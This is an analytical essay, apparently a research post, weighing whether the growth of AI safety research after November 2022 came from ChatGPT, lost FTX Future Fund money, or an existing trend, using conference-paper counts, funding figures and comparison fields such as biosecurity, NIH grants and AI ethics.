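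Open Philanthropy's figure rises from $63.6 million in 2024 to $400 million in 2025 partly because the definition changed. The 2025 figure includes every public grant from two of its funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more generally. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is a fairer comparison because it reported its own figures for both years, and its 2025 total was more than double its 2024 total. The 2026 figures are much rougher. Longview's is double what it appears to have given by June, and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess at how much of a planned $1 billion will go to AI safety.

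Even if the true figures for 2025 were half as large, AI safety organisations would still have received several times what the Future Fund gave the field in 2022. Some of the newest money also exists because AI products have sold well. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the company that released ChatGPT, and at least one individual donor has sold OpenAI shares to give more to AI safety.

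## What grew, when, and who produced it

Research papers can test the three views in a way that funding totals can't, because the views predict growth at different times and from different people. If capability progress drove the growth, research should have sped up once people had time to react to ChatGPT, and many of the new authors should be outsiders whose salaries never depended on safety donors. If donors' money drove it, safety organisations and their grantees should have written most of the extra papers. If the field was continuing on its old path, the number of papers should have risen at about the same rate after 2022 as before.

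### Safety papers at three conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Three of the most prestigious are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). These three usually accept 20% to 30% of submissions.

A classification published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to assign each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: the safety of advanced AI, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total.

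| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

In 2024, the number of safety papers rose to 3.7 times its 2023 level, the largest proportional jump since 2020. Larger conferences explain only a small part of this, since total accepted papers rose by about a third.

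A model given only a title and abstract will misclassify some papers, and the compilers admit that the border between safety and neighbouring subjects is fuzzy. They also had no reliable way to score each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk, so a narrow paper loosely connected to the subject counts the same as a central one.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, finds almost the same percentages in a wider set of conferences. The paper argues that safety research neglects harm to Black people, and tests this by classifying 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers made up 1.5% of the total in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025.

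The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 59% of Silva's papers, both projects used DeepSeek models, and their four classes are nearly identical. As a better check, Silva reran samples through Google's Gemma, a model from a different family. The two models' results matched for 98% of papers on whether to keep them as safety or ethics papers, and for 85% on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to stay in the study.

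### Which papers could ChatGPT have prompted?

Researchers finish conference papers months before they present them. ICLR met from 1 to 5 May 2023, the week Hinton's departure from Google became news, but researchers had submitted their papers by 28 September 2022, when FTX was still in business and ChatGPT was nine weeks from launch. ICLR also barred changes to a paper's list of authors after 21 September, so nobody could have joined a paper as a co-author in response to ChatGPT.

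ICLR lists 28 September 2023 as the next year's deadline. ICML takes papers around the end of January and NeurIPS in May. The table combines these dates with Silva's counts of accepted papers. The last column assumes that each conference had the same share of safety papers as the three combined that year. This is roughly right, since the three shares were similar in the 2026 classification.

| Conference | Papers due | Time from ChatGPT's launch | Accepted papers | Estimated safety papers |
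|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | September 2022 | 9 weeks before | 1,573 | 24 |
| ICML 2023 | January 2023 | About 8 weeks after | 1,828 | 28 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | May 2023 | About 5½ months after | 3,218 | 49 |
| ICLR 2024 | September 2023 | 10 months after | 2,260 | 94 |
| ICML 2024 | Around 1 February 2024 | About 14 months after | 2,610 | 108 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | May 2024 | Nearly 18 months after | 4,034 | 168 |

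About a quarter of the 2023 safety papers therefore can't have been a response to ChatGPT. Another quarter, the ICML papers, were due only eight weeks after the launch. A few people can have an idea, run experiments and write them up in that time, but most of these papers must have been under way before the launch. NeurIPS authors had time for a short project. All the 2024 papers had deadlines at least ten months after the launch.

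Suppose a doctoral student tries ChatGPT in December 2022, reads about safety through the spring and runs her experiments over the summer. She submits a paper to ICLR in September 2023 and presents it in May 2024, so it counts towards 2024 even though she reacted to ChatGPT within a month of its launch.

The conferences accepted far more safety papers in 2024 than they would have if the earlier trend had continued. From 2020 to 2022, safety's share of accepted papers grew by about 16% a year, which would have led to about 74 safety papers in 2023 and 116 in 2024. Measured from 2019, the share grew by 42% a year, which would have led to about 90 papers in 2023 and 173 in 2024, though this rate depends on a first year with only nine papers. The conferences actually accepted 101 in 2023, slightly above the faster projection, and 370 in 2024, more than double it.

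This is a problem for the view that the field was already growing, at least as an explanation of published research. That view fits headcounts and the founding of technical groups fairly well, because both seemed to continue their earlier trends after 2022. Small counts fluctuate, so the true trend in papers may have been steeper than the rise from nine in 2019 to 48 in 2022 shows. An older database of safety research even recorded fewer technical works in 2020 than in 2019, for reasons its compilers couldn't determine. But to reach 370 papers by 2024 on a steady trend, safety's share would have had to double every year from 2022, and nothing in the earlier figures suggests that it was about to.

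Preprints, which authors post online without waiting for a conference, should show the change sooner. They do. The count in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* comes from a keyword search of arXiv, the main site for preprints in the field:

| Year | Safety preprints | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | |
| 2022 | 427 | +22% |
| 2023 | 890 | +108% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | +146% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | +74% |

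Growth in preprints sped up in 2023, and growth in conference papers sped up in 2024. The two counts used different methods, and both roughly fit the timing of a response to ChatGPT or to the other advances of those months.

The same delay applies to the loss of the Future Fund. Someone who lost a grant in November 2022 may still have finished papers already under way, so any reduction in papers caused by the collapse would also appear mostly in 2024. Since that year's total already reflects any such loss, either the loss was small compared with whatever was increasing research, or the Future Fund had not been paying for many conference papers.

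### ChatGPT or language models in general

The timing of the growth fits ChatGPT's launch well, but a large part of the research could not have used ChatGPT. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest subject in the 2026 classification, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Silva finds that 37.6% of safety papers analyse the insides of models. Interpretability researchers usually need to download the model they study, and OpenAI never released ChatGPT's model for download. Meta released its Llama 2 language models for download in July 2023, two months before the deadline for ICLR 2024.

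ChatGPT may have made these researchers want to study language models, while other releases gave them models to work on. Both are forms of capability progress, but if the other releases mattered more, the growth would have begun whenever good models became easy to download, even if ChatGPT had not launched in November 2022.

Interpretability also sped up later than the rest of the field. *Genealogy* counts 81 interpretability preprints in 2022, 125 in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. Growth was fastest in 2025, which a single shock in late 2022 doesn't easily explain. The pattern would fit a subject that becomes easier to study as more models and tools appear.

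Researchers also had career reasons to switch. Once language models had become the most discussed subject in machine learning, a doctoral student looking for a topic had good reason to work on them, whether or not she worried about existential risk. Some of the topics, such as how to stop a chatbot giving dangerous instructions, count as safety. In Silva's sample, 37% of safety papers don't describe any harm in their abstracts. That share is high if alarm drew researchers to the field, though they may leave their motives out of an abstract.

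### Did the meaning of safety widen?

The number of safety papers could also have risen because more work came to count as safety. Researchers had an incentive to use the word "safety" once it became popular. The forum post *You should go to ML conferences* finds hundreds of papers that give safety concerns as a motive, and describes about a third of the papers that won best-paper awards at ICML one year as relevant to safety or alignment.

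Relabelling would badly distort a keyword search. It should distort the 2026 classification less, because the model applied one definition to every year and could classify a 2020 paper as safety even if it never used the word. But the model relied on abstracts, so papers whose abstracts discuss dangers are more likely to be classified as safety.

Silva's definition creates a less obvious problem. It classifies research on tricking image-recognition systems into making mistakes as reliability, but research on tricking large language models as safety. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2021 and chatbots in 2024 would therefore have entered the field in Silva's data, perhaps without much change in her methods or motives. Many people made that move after ChatGPT because chatbots had become the more interesting target.

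Silva's breakdown by subject gives some idea of how much a wider definition could matter. Work on attacking, defending, training and testing models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, or from about 6 papers to about 770. Excluding all of it is surely too strict, but the remaining papers, mostly on interpretability and supervising AI systems, still grew from about 28 to about 510. That is an eighteenfold rise at conferences that had grown only threefold. A wider definition may therefore account for a good part of the increase, but there was a large increase without it.

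Training methods cause a similar difficulty. *Genealogy* counts 43 preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback and related techniques in 2022 and 1,010 in 2024, as companies adopted them to make chatbots useful. The 2026 classification is more selective, but it still includes 457 papers on alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people intend. Excluding them all would remove about a fifth of its safety papers.

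The definition makes an enormous difference to the size of the field:

- ETO estimates that safety makes up 2% of all AI research.
- Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, count 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, which is about 12%.
- Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use a broad definition that includes robustness and verification. When Silva reclassified 1,882 papers that they had counted as safety, only 27% stayed in the safety class.

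To explain why the field grew, when it grew matters more than how large it was, and the broader counts are less informative about timing. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that publications have increased at an accelerating rate since 2016 and attributes part of this to the spread of deep learning, the use of large neural networks. Under such a broad definition, the growth of safety research looks much more like a long trend than a response to the events of November 2022.

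At the other extreme, very few conference papers deal directly with the worst dangers. Silva counts only 28 papers from 2020 to 2025, or 1.3% of the safety papers, on four subjects close to the field's original worries: models that scheme or deceive, control of models that might be working against their users, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Anyone who counts only such work as safety can't conclude much from the conference figures about whether ChatGPT made safety research grow.

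### Who wrote the papers

The 2026 classification also looked for the funding behind each safety paper. It searched the paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check whether each match was a real connection or only a passing mention.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a connection, though nine papers are too few for that share to mean much. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve had one. Most of the recent safety papers at these conferences therefore came from people with no visible connection to the field's own organisations or donors.

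About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers from the whole period had a connection. Subtracting the 5 from 2019 and the 150 from 2026 leaves about 445 for the years between, or a third of those years' safety papers, provided that the compilers applied the same rule throughout. This average doesn't show who produced the 2024 jump, but by 2026 outsiders clearly wrote most of the papers. Between 2019 and 2026, the annual number of papers with a connection rose by 145, and the number without one rose by about 800.

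This helps explain why papers grew so much faster than McAleese's headcounts. His estimate of technical staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while safety papers at the three conferences rose more than fifteenfold. Staff at safety organisations can't have become that much more productive, so most of the new papers probably came from the university and company researchers whom Ben, one of McAleese's readers, thought the headcount had missed.

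Most of the outsiders already had jobs. ETO lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of safety articles under its broad definition, with Tsinghua University fifth. None of these institutions depends on Open Philanthropy to exist. A professor at one of these universities can move two students from image recognition to chatbot safety without asking a safety donor for money, so losing the Future Fund would not have stopped her. Relatively few of the newcomers seem to have come from AI ethics, the most obvious neighbouring field. Roytburg and Miller find that safety and ethics researchers mostly co-author papers within their own field, scoring 83.1% on a measure of how much people stick to their own group.

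The capability view therefore explains the growth in published research better than the money view does. Universities and companies largely funded the work with money they already had, which researchers chose to spend on a different subject. The money view is stronger if the new work relied on earlier work that donors had funded. A student can start an interpretability project in 2024 partly because other people spent years developing the methods. ETO finds that the average safety article has 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Other researchers evidently used the earlier work, though citations don't show who paid for it.

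The search for funders will also have missed some connections. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of links to organisations, and including them would raise the count from 150 to only about 167. Public money may be a larger omission. A university paper funded by a National Science Foundation grant for safe machine learning could look like an outsider's work, even though the grant existed to produce safety research.

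Donors who funded authors directly also appear quite often in the acknowledgments. Open Philanthropy is named in 120 papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder on the list. The Long-Term Future Fund is named in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. If the Future Fund was on the list, it directly supported few of these papers, though authors may well have preferred not to thank FTX in print after November 2022.

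### Research that conferences miss

The compilers warn against treating their figures as a measure of the whole field. Much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, and conference papers mainly show how far the subject has spread into ordinary AI research.

Donors probably matter much more to work that isn't published at conferences. Redwood Research received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy between 2021 and 2023 and another $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022, according to *Genealogy*. It developed much of the research on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. Only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers in the 2026 classification are about control. Redwood also worked on other subjects, but conference papers alone barely reflect one of the donors' largest investments.

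The classification also captures little governance research, with only 26 papers on policy and governance in eight years, because people who work on the subject mostly write reports for officials rather than papers for machine-learning conferences.

MATS, the training programme, led 48 papers in the classification, more than any other organisation. According to a comment on *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of who writes with whom, MATS contributed to about 185 papers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different periods and MATS also helped with papers that other organisations led. They still suggest that much of the programme's research never reached these three conferences.

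*What holds AI safety together?* maps the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. It places universities at the centre of the network and describes the leading AI companies as surprisingly insular. The commenter suspected that universities only look central because training programmes borrow mentors from them. When that happens, a donor pays for the newcomer, but a university's name appears on the paper. Kidd, who helps run MATS, thought adding papers from MATS and similar programmes would bring the sample to 400 to 500. He has an interest in showing how much these programmes produce, but their papers are public, so anyone can count them.

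The 2026 classification partly avoids this mistake because it credits a training programme even when its name appears only in the acknowledgments, but it still omits research that nobody submitted. If the loss of the Future Fund did prevent some research, part of it was probably work that would not have been submitted anyway. The fund made some large grants to organisations such as Redwood, but most of its AI grants were much smaller, and some went to individuals with untested ideas. A count of accepted papers would not show the loss of reports and forum posts that such people would otherwise have written from 2023 onwards.

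### People who wanted to join

Newcomers who aren't already professors or doctoral students need someone to pay them, so applications and paid places don't necessarily rise and fall together. MATS accepted about 60 people in the summer of 2023, roughly double its intake a year earlier, despite the loss of the Future Fund, but it turned away about 400 others. The capability view can explain why people wanted a place, but the number of places depended on money and mentors. One summer's applications also can't show how many people would have applied without ChatGPT.

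The number of applications also depends on how much money is on offer. The Future Fund's open call, many months before ChatGPT, drew nearly three times as many applications as Lightspeed Grants did in 2023. The Future Fund covered many other causes and had far more to give away, so more people thought it worth applying. The difference therefore doesn't show that interest in AI safety fell by two-thirds, and a rise in applications after a new funder opens isn't clear evidence that a product launch changed people's minds.

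Attendance at meetings is less sensitive to this, because people don't go expecting a salary. Organisers of safety meet-ups at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS reported between 150 and 300 people at their events in 2023 and 2024, according to ICLR's page for a later meet-up. Most people at such conferences already study or work in machine learning. Those who went on to write safety papers could often do so on their existing salary or stipend, whereas applicants rejected by MATS had to find another funder or keep their old jobs.

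## How fields hit by only one of the shocks fared

AI safety's own records show how the field changed after November 2022, but not how much of the change came from each shock. Comparing it with fields hit by only one shock may help separate the two effects. The table sorts four fields by whether they lost FTX money and whether ChatGPT directly affected their subject.

| | Lost FTX money | Lost little or no FTX money |
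|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT directly affected the subject | AI safety | AI ethics and fairness |
| ChatGPT had little to do with the subject | Biosecurity | Most other research, such as medicine |

Suppose that over the next two years medical research grew by 10%, biosecurity by 5%, AI ethics by 45% and AI safety by 40%. Medical research is the baseline, the growth expected without either shock. Biosecurity grew five percentage points less, so losing FTX money seems to have reduced growth by five points. AI ethics grew 35 points more than the baseline, so ChatGPT seems to have added 35. Combining both effects with the baseline gives 40%, which is AI safety's growth in this invented example. Economists call this method difference in differences because it compares how much each field changed rather than how large each field was.

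If AI safety had grown by 60% instead, the extra 20 percentage points would need another explanation. ChatGPT might have helped AI safety more than it helped AI ethics, or the four fields might have been growing at different rates anyway. The method assumes that the fields would have grown at similar rates without the shocks and that a shock to one field did not affect the others, but both assumptions are questionable for the real fields.

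### Biosecurity after FTX

Biosecurity covers the prevention of dangerous disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, and preparation for them. By June 2022 the Future Fund had given $30 million to work on biological risk and recovery from catastrophes, half as much again as it had given to AI. It also distributed the money differently:

| How the Future Fund chose the grant | Biological risk and recovery | AI |
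|---|---|---|
| Recommended by people outside the fund | 11 grants, $1 million | 60 grants, $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 16 grants, $12 million | 15 grants, $5 million |
| Chosen by the fund's own staff | 3 grants, $18 million | 1 grant, $5 million |

The average biosecurity grant was about $1 million, nearly four times the average for AI, and three grants made up more than half of the biosecurity money. When the fund failed, biosecurity therefore lost a source of large grants for a few projects, while AI safety mostly lost a source of small grants for many people. These losses could do quite different damage even if the amounts were equal.

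Little public evidence shows what happened to the biosecurity recipients. ProPublica's suspended grant and the gifts that Stanford returned were largely for work on pandemics, so the collapse disrupted some of that work. But these cases don't show how many projects closed, found another donor or carried on with less money.

Nobody seems to have published a headcount of biosecurity staff for these years comparable to McAleese's estimates for AI safety. A reliable total for 2023 philanthropy would help, but it would still depend on what counts as biosecurity. Governments already spent billions of dollars preparing for epidemics and biological attacks, so FTX's money was a tiny part of biosecurity funding in the broad sense, but a much larger part of funding for the small field that works on the worst possible pandemics.

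Even with good figures, the waning of COVID-19 would make the comparison difficult. The World Health Organization declared an end to the global health emergency in May 2023, six months after FTX failed. The pandemic had drawn unusual attention and money to biosecurity, and some of that attention and money would probably have gone elsewhere in 2023 even if FTX had survived. A fall in biosecurity funding that year would therefore overstate the damage from FTX's collapse.

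Biosecurity also shared its main surviving donor, Open Philanthropy, with AI safety. When Open Philanthropy set its new funding bar, it ranked grants for both fields in the same list. Suppose a donor like this plans to split $100 million evenly between the two, but gives AI safety $70 million after ChatGPT makes AI projects look more urgent. Biosecurity loses $20 million because of ChatGPT, but an analyst who assumed that ChatGPT didn't affect biosecurity would attribute the loss to FTX.

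ChatGPT could also help biosecurity. In 2023 governments started asking whether chatbots might help someone make a biological weapon, and the Bletchley Declaration named biotechnology as an area of particular concern. This gave specialists in dangerous diseases a new reason to take part in discussions about AI. Because the two effects work in opposite directions, it's hard to know whether biosecurity's growth in 2023 would even overstate or understate what the loss of FTX did to it.

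### Scientists who lose a grant

Medical research provides better evidence about losing funding, though the setting is very different. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of such research, has reviewers score applications and generally funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. Applicants who narrowly succeed are probably much like those who narrowly fail, so comparing the two groups is close to a natural experiment.

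Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) made this comparison in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, using NIH applications from 1980 to 2000. NIH sometimes funds a project with a slightly worse score, so they used an applicant's position relative to the cutoff to predict the chance of a grant, then estimated the grant's effect. A standard research grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to roughly one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of only about 7%.

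The effect is surprisingly small for so much money. Jacob and Lefgren attribute this to rejected applicants often finding money elsewhere. Most NIH applicants were also established scientists with a university post, a laboratory and colleagues who could include them in other projects, so they could keep publishing for quite a while after a rejection.

This supports the idea that the loss of the Future Fund had little effect on safety research by professors and their students. It is much weaker evidence about the whole field. When an applicant narrowly misses an NIH grant, NIH gives the money to somebody else, and the applicant can approach other funders whose resources haven't changed. When the Future Fund failed, its entire budget disappeared and its grantees went to the same few donors at the same time. Multiplying the estimated effect of one grant on one scientist by the number of grants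 therefore doesn't show how losing a funder affects a field.

The choice of outcome also matters. Jacob and Lefgren counted the applicant's publications, but a senior scientist can keep publishing while the people she employed have to leave. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) followed those people in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linking university payroll records to American tax and census data. They studied laboratories with a single major NIH grant and compared changes in staff employment between those that waited more than 30 days for their funding to be renewed and those that had no such gap.

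A funding interruption raised the probability that a staff member was no longer working in the United States by three percentage points, or about 40%, implying a rise from roughly 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of the additional people who stopped working there seem to have left the country for good, and they became far less likely to publish. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and other junior staff suffered most.

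Many of the Future Fund's AI grantees resembled these junior staff more than Jacob and Lefgren's applicants. Kettnaker, the Cambridge doctoral student, was in much the same position. The laboratories in the funding-gap study were usually waiting for a renewal, whereas the Future Fund never resumed funding, so its collapse might well have done more harm than those gaps did.

Someone who can train language models has better alternatives than most junior biologists. If she loses a grant for independent safety research and joins the safety team at an AI company, she leaves her project but stays in the field. The 40% increase therefore can't be applied directly to AI safety. The studies do suggest looking for damage among people without permanent posts rather than in the output of established scientists.

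### The JEHT Foundation and the Madoff fraud

Criminal justice reform offers a closer parallel to the collapse of a whole funder. The JEHT Foundation had supported this work since 2000 with money from Jeanne Levy-Church and Kenneth Levy-Church, whose wealth the financier Bernard Madoff managed. Days after Madoff's arrest for fraud in December 2008, the foundation announced that it would stop making grants immediately and close at the end of January.

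Like the Future Fund's grantees, JEHT's grantees had done nothing to cause the loss and had little time to prepare. But JEHT's donors were victims of fraud, so reformers did not have to explain a crime by their most famous supporter, as the Future Fund's grantees did when its main donor committed fraud. The reformers' case is therefore closer to a pure funding shock.

JEHT's closure coincided with a financial crisis that also reduced what other foundations could give, which would make the closure look more harmful than it was. At the same time, the recession left American states short of money. Because prisons are expensive, some politicians who had shown little interest in reform now had a reason to consider shorter sentences and better support for people leaving prison. In 2010 the number of people in state and federal prisons fell for the first time since 1972.

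The recession that hurt donors also made governments more receptive to prison reform, just as ChatGPT made governments more willing to listen to AI safety researchers after FTX failed. The fall in the prison population after JEHT closed is therefore weak evidence that the foundation's money had mattered little. Prison numbers are also a poor measure of how many reform organisations survived. Without a record of how JEHT's grantees fared compared with similar groups that had other funders, the damage can't be reliably estimated from this case. The case is still a second example of a field whose cause advanced soon after it lost a major donor, for reasons that had little to do with the donor.

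### Effective altruism after the scandal

The effective altruism movement lost the same donor as AI safety and also had to answer for him. AnonymousEAForumAccount (2023), in *How has FTX’s collapse impacted EA?*, collected public measures of the movement's activity about a year later:

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | Average gain of 289 a month from June 2020 | Average loss of 153 a month to September 2023 |
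| New Giving What We Can pledges | 2022 rate | About 70% lower in 2023 |
| Donations through EA Funds, January to September | 2022 total | 23% lower in 2023 |
| Donors to EA Funds in December, compared with November | 36% more, on average over five years | 6% more in 2022 |

The loss of the Future Fund's grants doesn't easily explain the fall in pledges. Giving What We Can asks people to promise a share of their income, usually 10%, to effective charities. Someone with an ordinary salary could afford this just as well in December 2022 as in October. The same applies to most people who gave through EA Funds, which collects donations and passes them on to projects its managers select. Its number of monthly donors had grown year on year in every month since it opened in 2017, until December 2022. By September 2023 the number was about 20% lower than a year earlier.

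Many people in effective altruism lost confidence in the movement after FTX collapsed. When the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed the movement's members in December 2022, 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate with effective altruism because of the crisis. AnonymousEAForumAccount thought people had discussed the second finding far too little. Further controversies followed in early 2023, including one over the movement's handling of sexual misconduct by a prominent member, so figures for 2023 reflect more than FTX.

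FTX's failure therefore looks like two shocks, one to funding and one to reputation. The reputational shock is easy to overlook in AI safety because organisations kept growing. It is visible in the movement's figures because they include behaviour that didn't depend on FTX grants.

They don't measure the reputational damage cleanly, though. Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, agreed in a reply to the post that FTX had done more harm than many people in the movement recognised, but he thought the post overstated it. He pointed to several other causes:

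- The organisation's parent charity had told it to pause its giving-season campaigns around the time of the crisis, as part of the legal response.
- Large donations had been falling since early 2022, when technology shares and cryptocurrencies lost value.
- Pledges had risen in 2022 during publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, and would probably have fallen back anyway.

Freeman's daily figures showed a sharp drop in new pledgers and donors in mid-November. Weak markets can't explain such a sudden drop, but the paused campaigns might explain part of it. He also said that existing members, whom the organisation relied on to persuade others, had become less willing to speak up for it. Reputational damage would then reduce recruitment even among people who had never heard of Bankman-Fried.

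The newsletter figures also combine the effects of money and reputation. Less advertising brings in fewer new subscribers and disappointed members cancel, so either could explain a net loss of 153 subscribers a month. AnonymousEAForumAccount said separate figures for new subscriptions and cancellations were among the data that would help distinguish the two causes.

Donations could also respond to a specific appeal. In September 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund's managers reported their funding shortage, the fund received $875,000 through EA Funds, compared with $1.3 million in the previous eight months combined. Largely because of this and an unusually good month for another fund, total donations went from 35% below the previous year at the end of August to 23% below a month later. Some donors were evidently still willing to fund work that included AI safety, whatever they thought of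 the movement's leaders.

A reader named Jason raised a problem with using 2022 as the baseline. Public interest in the risks of powerful AI grew a great deal in 2023, and effective altruists had been discussing those risks for years. A forecaster who knew in September 2022 that this interest was coming would have expected the movement to grow faster than usual. If ChatGPT did bring in some new people, the fall in pledges and subscriptions understates the harm done by the scandal and the lost money. The movement therefore belongs partly with biosecurity in the table's lower left cell and partly beside AI safety.

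80,000 Hours, the careers charity, did better than most of the effective altruism movement. Bella, a member of its outreach staff, said in a reply to the post that website visits, newsletter sign-ups, podcast listening and applications for advice all dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered in the third quarter. She thought lower interest in effective altruism after FTX was probably one cause of the dip, but the charity had also spent very little on marketing in late 2022. It probably had the largest outreach team in the movement, with three full-time staff. Spending on outreach, curiosity about AI and people forgetting about FTX may each have contributed to the recovery.

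For AI safety, this recovery matters more than the fall in pledges, because 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on risks from AI. A person can decline to pledge 10% of her salary to charity and still want a safety job, and she may not connect the two. When Rethink Priorities interviewed university students after the collapse, only 13 of the 233 who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. Newcomers who discovered AI safety through ChatGPT were probably even less likely to hold the fraud against the field.

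The reputational shock may therefore have done most harm among people already close to effective altruism, an important source of AI safety staff before 2022. If growth after 2022 relied more on outsiders, the field could keep growing even as that source weakened. That would fit the conference papers, where most recent authors have no visible connection to the field's own organisations or donors. It would also mean that the field's net growth understates ChatGPT's effect, because some of the people ChatGPT drew in replaced those the scandal had put off.

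### Papers on AI ethics and fairness

AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination by automated systems and the use of these systems without proper accountability. ChatGPT gave both AI ethics and AI safety researchers a new system to examine and a larger audience. But AI ethics lost little when FTX failed, because the field had mostly grown without effective altruist money and fairness was not among the Future Fund's main interests.

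The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), allows a rough comparison. It uses keywords to find papers on responsible AI at six conferences: ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, the general AI conference AAAI, and two that specialise in ethics and society.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Security and safety | 276 | 521 | 641 |
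| Transparency and explainability | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 213 | 186 | 248 |

In 2024, the first year in which most authors would have had time to react to ChatGPT, fairness papers increased by 92% and security and safety papers by 89%. If the loss of FTX money had held safety papers back, we would expect safety to have grown more slowly than fairness. The difference of three percentage points is far too small to show this, and safety grew faster in 2025.

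Papers on transparency fell by about 10% and those on privacy by about 13%, even though the largest conferences accepted many more papers in 2024 than in 2023. Larger conferences therefore can't be the main reason papers on fairness and safety nearly doubled. The arrival of powerful public chatbots is a plausible reason researchers were drawn to those two subjects in particular.

The earlier trend is less clear. The chart's labels are crowded, so the 2022 figures are uncertain, but they appear to be about 169 papers on fairness and 285 on security and safety. If so, fairness grew by about a quarter in 2023 while security and safety fell slightly. If fairness was already growing faster before either shock could affect many papers, equal growth in 2024 would mean that security and safety had sped up more. But one year's change in counts this small is weak evidence for a difference in trend.

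The classification of safety papers described earlier gives a very different comparison. By its count, safety papers rose to 3.7 times their previous number in 2024, a percentage increase nearly three times that of Stanford HAI's fairness papers. Subtracting the fairness increase from the safety increase would imply that losing the Future Fund helped AI safety grow, which is hard to believe. ChatGPT may have affected safety research more than fairness research. Safety also started from far fewer papers, so the same number of newcomers would produce a larger percentage increase.

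Part of the gap comes from the methods. For 2025, the other classification found 744 safety papers at three conferences, while Stanford HAI found only 641 at six, even though it also counted security papers. Its keywords probably miss many safety papers or put them under another heading, such as transparency for research on the insides of models. They also let one paper count under several headings. The growth rates for fairness and safety are more comparable when both come from the same dataset, even though neither count is very precise.

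The comparison also depends on how separate the two fields are. If many ethics researchers had moved into safety, safety's growth would have come partly at the expense of ethics, and ethics could no longer show what happens to a field that the FTX collapse didn't affect. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found the fields to be about the same size under its broad definitions. At 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, it counted 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics, and only 609 that combined the two.

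Safety and ethics researchers also tend to work separately. Five steps from co-author to co-author connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of possible pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels "safety" and "ethics" had nothing to do with who works with whom. Still, just over half of researchers with at least two papers had worked on some combination of the two subjects. A single mixed paper is enough to put someone in that group, so this doesn't mean that half of them had switched fields. But the overlap makes ethics a less independent comparison than the small number of mixed papers suggests.

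AI ethics also had other reasons to grow. Companies were putting language models into products used by millions of people, which gave researchers new cases of bias to study, and governments were writing rules for these models. Both developments followed partly from ChatGPT, but governments had started working on legislation such as the European Union's AI Act long before November 2022.

The fairness counts support the view that progress in AI capabilities can expand research on AI's harms without much help from safety donors. They are weaker evidence that the Future Fund's money was unimportant to AI safety, because counting conference papers misses most of the independent research, training and policy work that donors paid for.

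## What one coincidence can and cannot identify

None of the comparison fields is similar enough to AI safety to serve as a control, so the argument from November 2022 still rests mostly on comparing one field before and after that month. Researchers who evaluate laws and health programmes often have no better evidence. They have developed a method for such cases and documented many examples where it went wrong.

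### One field and two shocks

In the strictest sense of "natural experiment" discussed in *Natural Experiments* (Titiunik, 2020), someone other than the researcher assigns a treatment by lottery. In one of Titiunik's studies, Texas state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to learn whether they would serve two or four years. Her own definition requires that an outside factor, not necessarily a lottery, decide who gets the treatment, that the researcher neither design the process nor know its exact odds, and that every unit have a real chance of ending up in either group.

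Both definitions require a second group, which AI safety lacks. Dunning, in *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences*, warns that the label's popularity has led people to apply it to studies without the main features of the design. Calling the events of November 2022 a natural experiment is a fair example of this.

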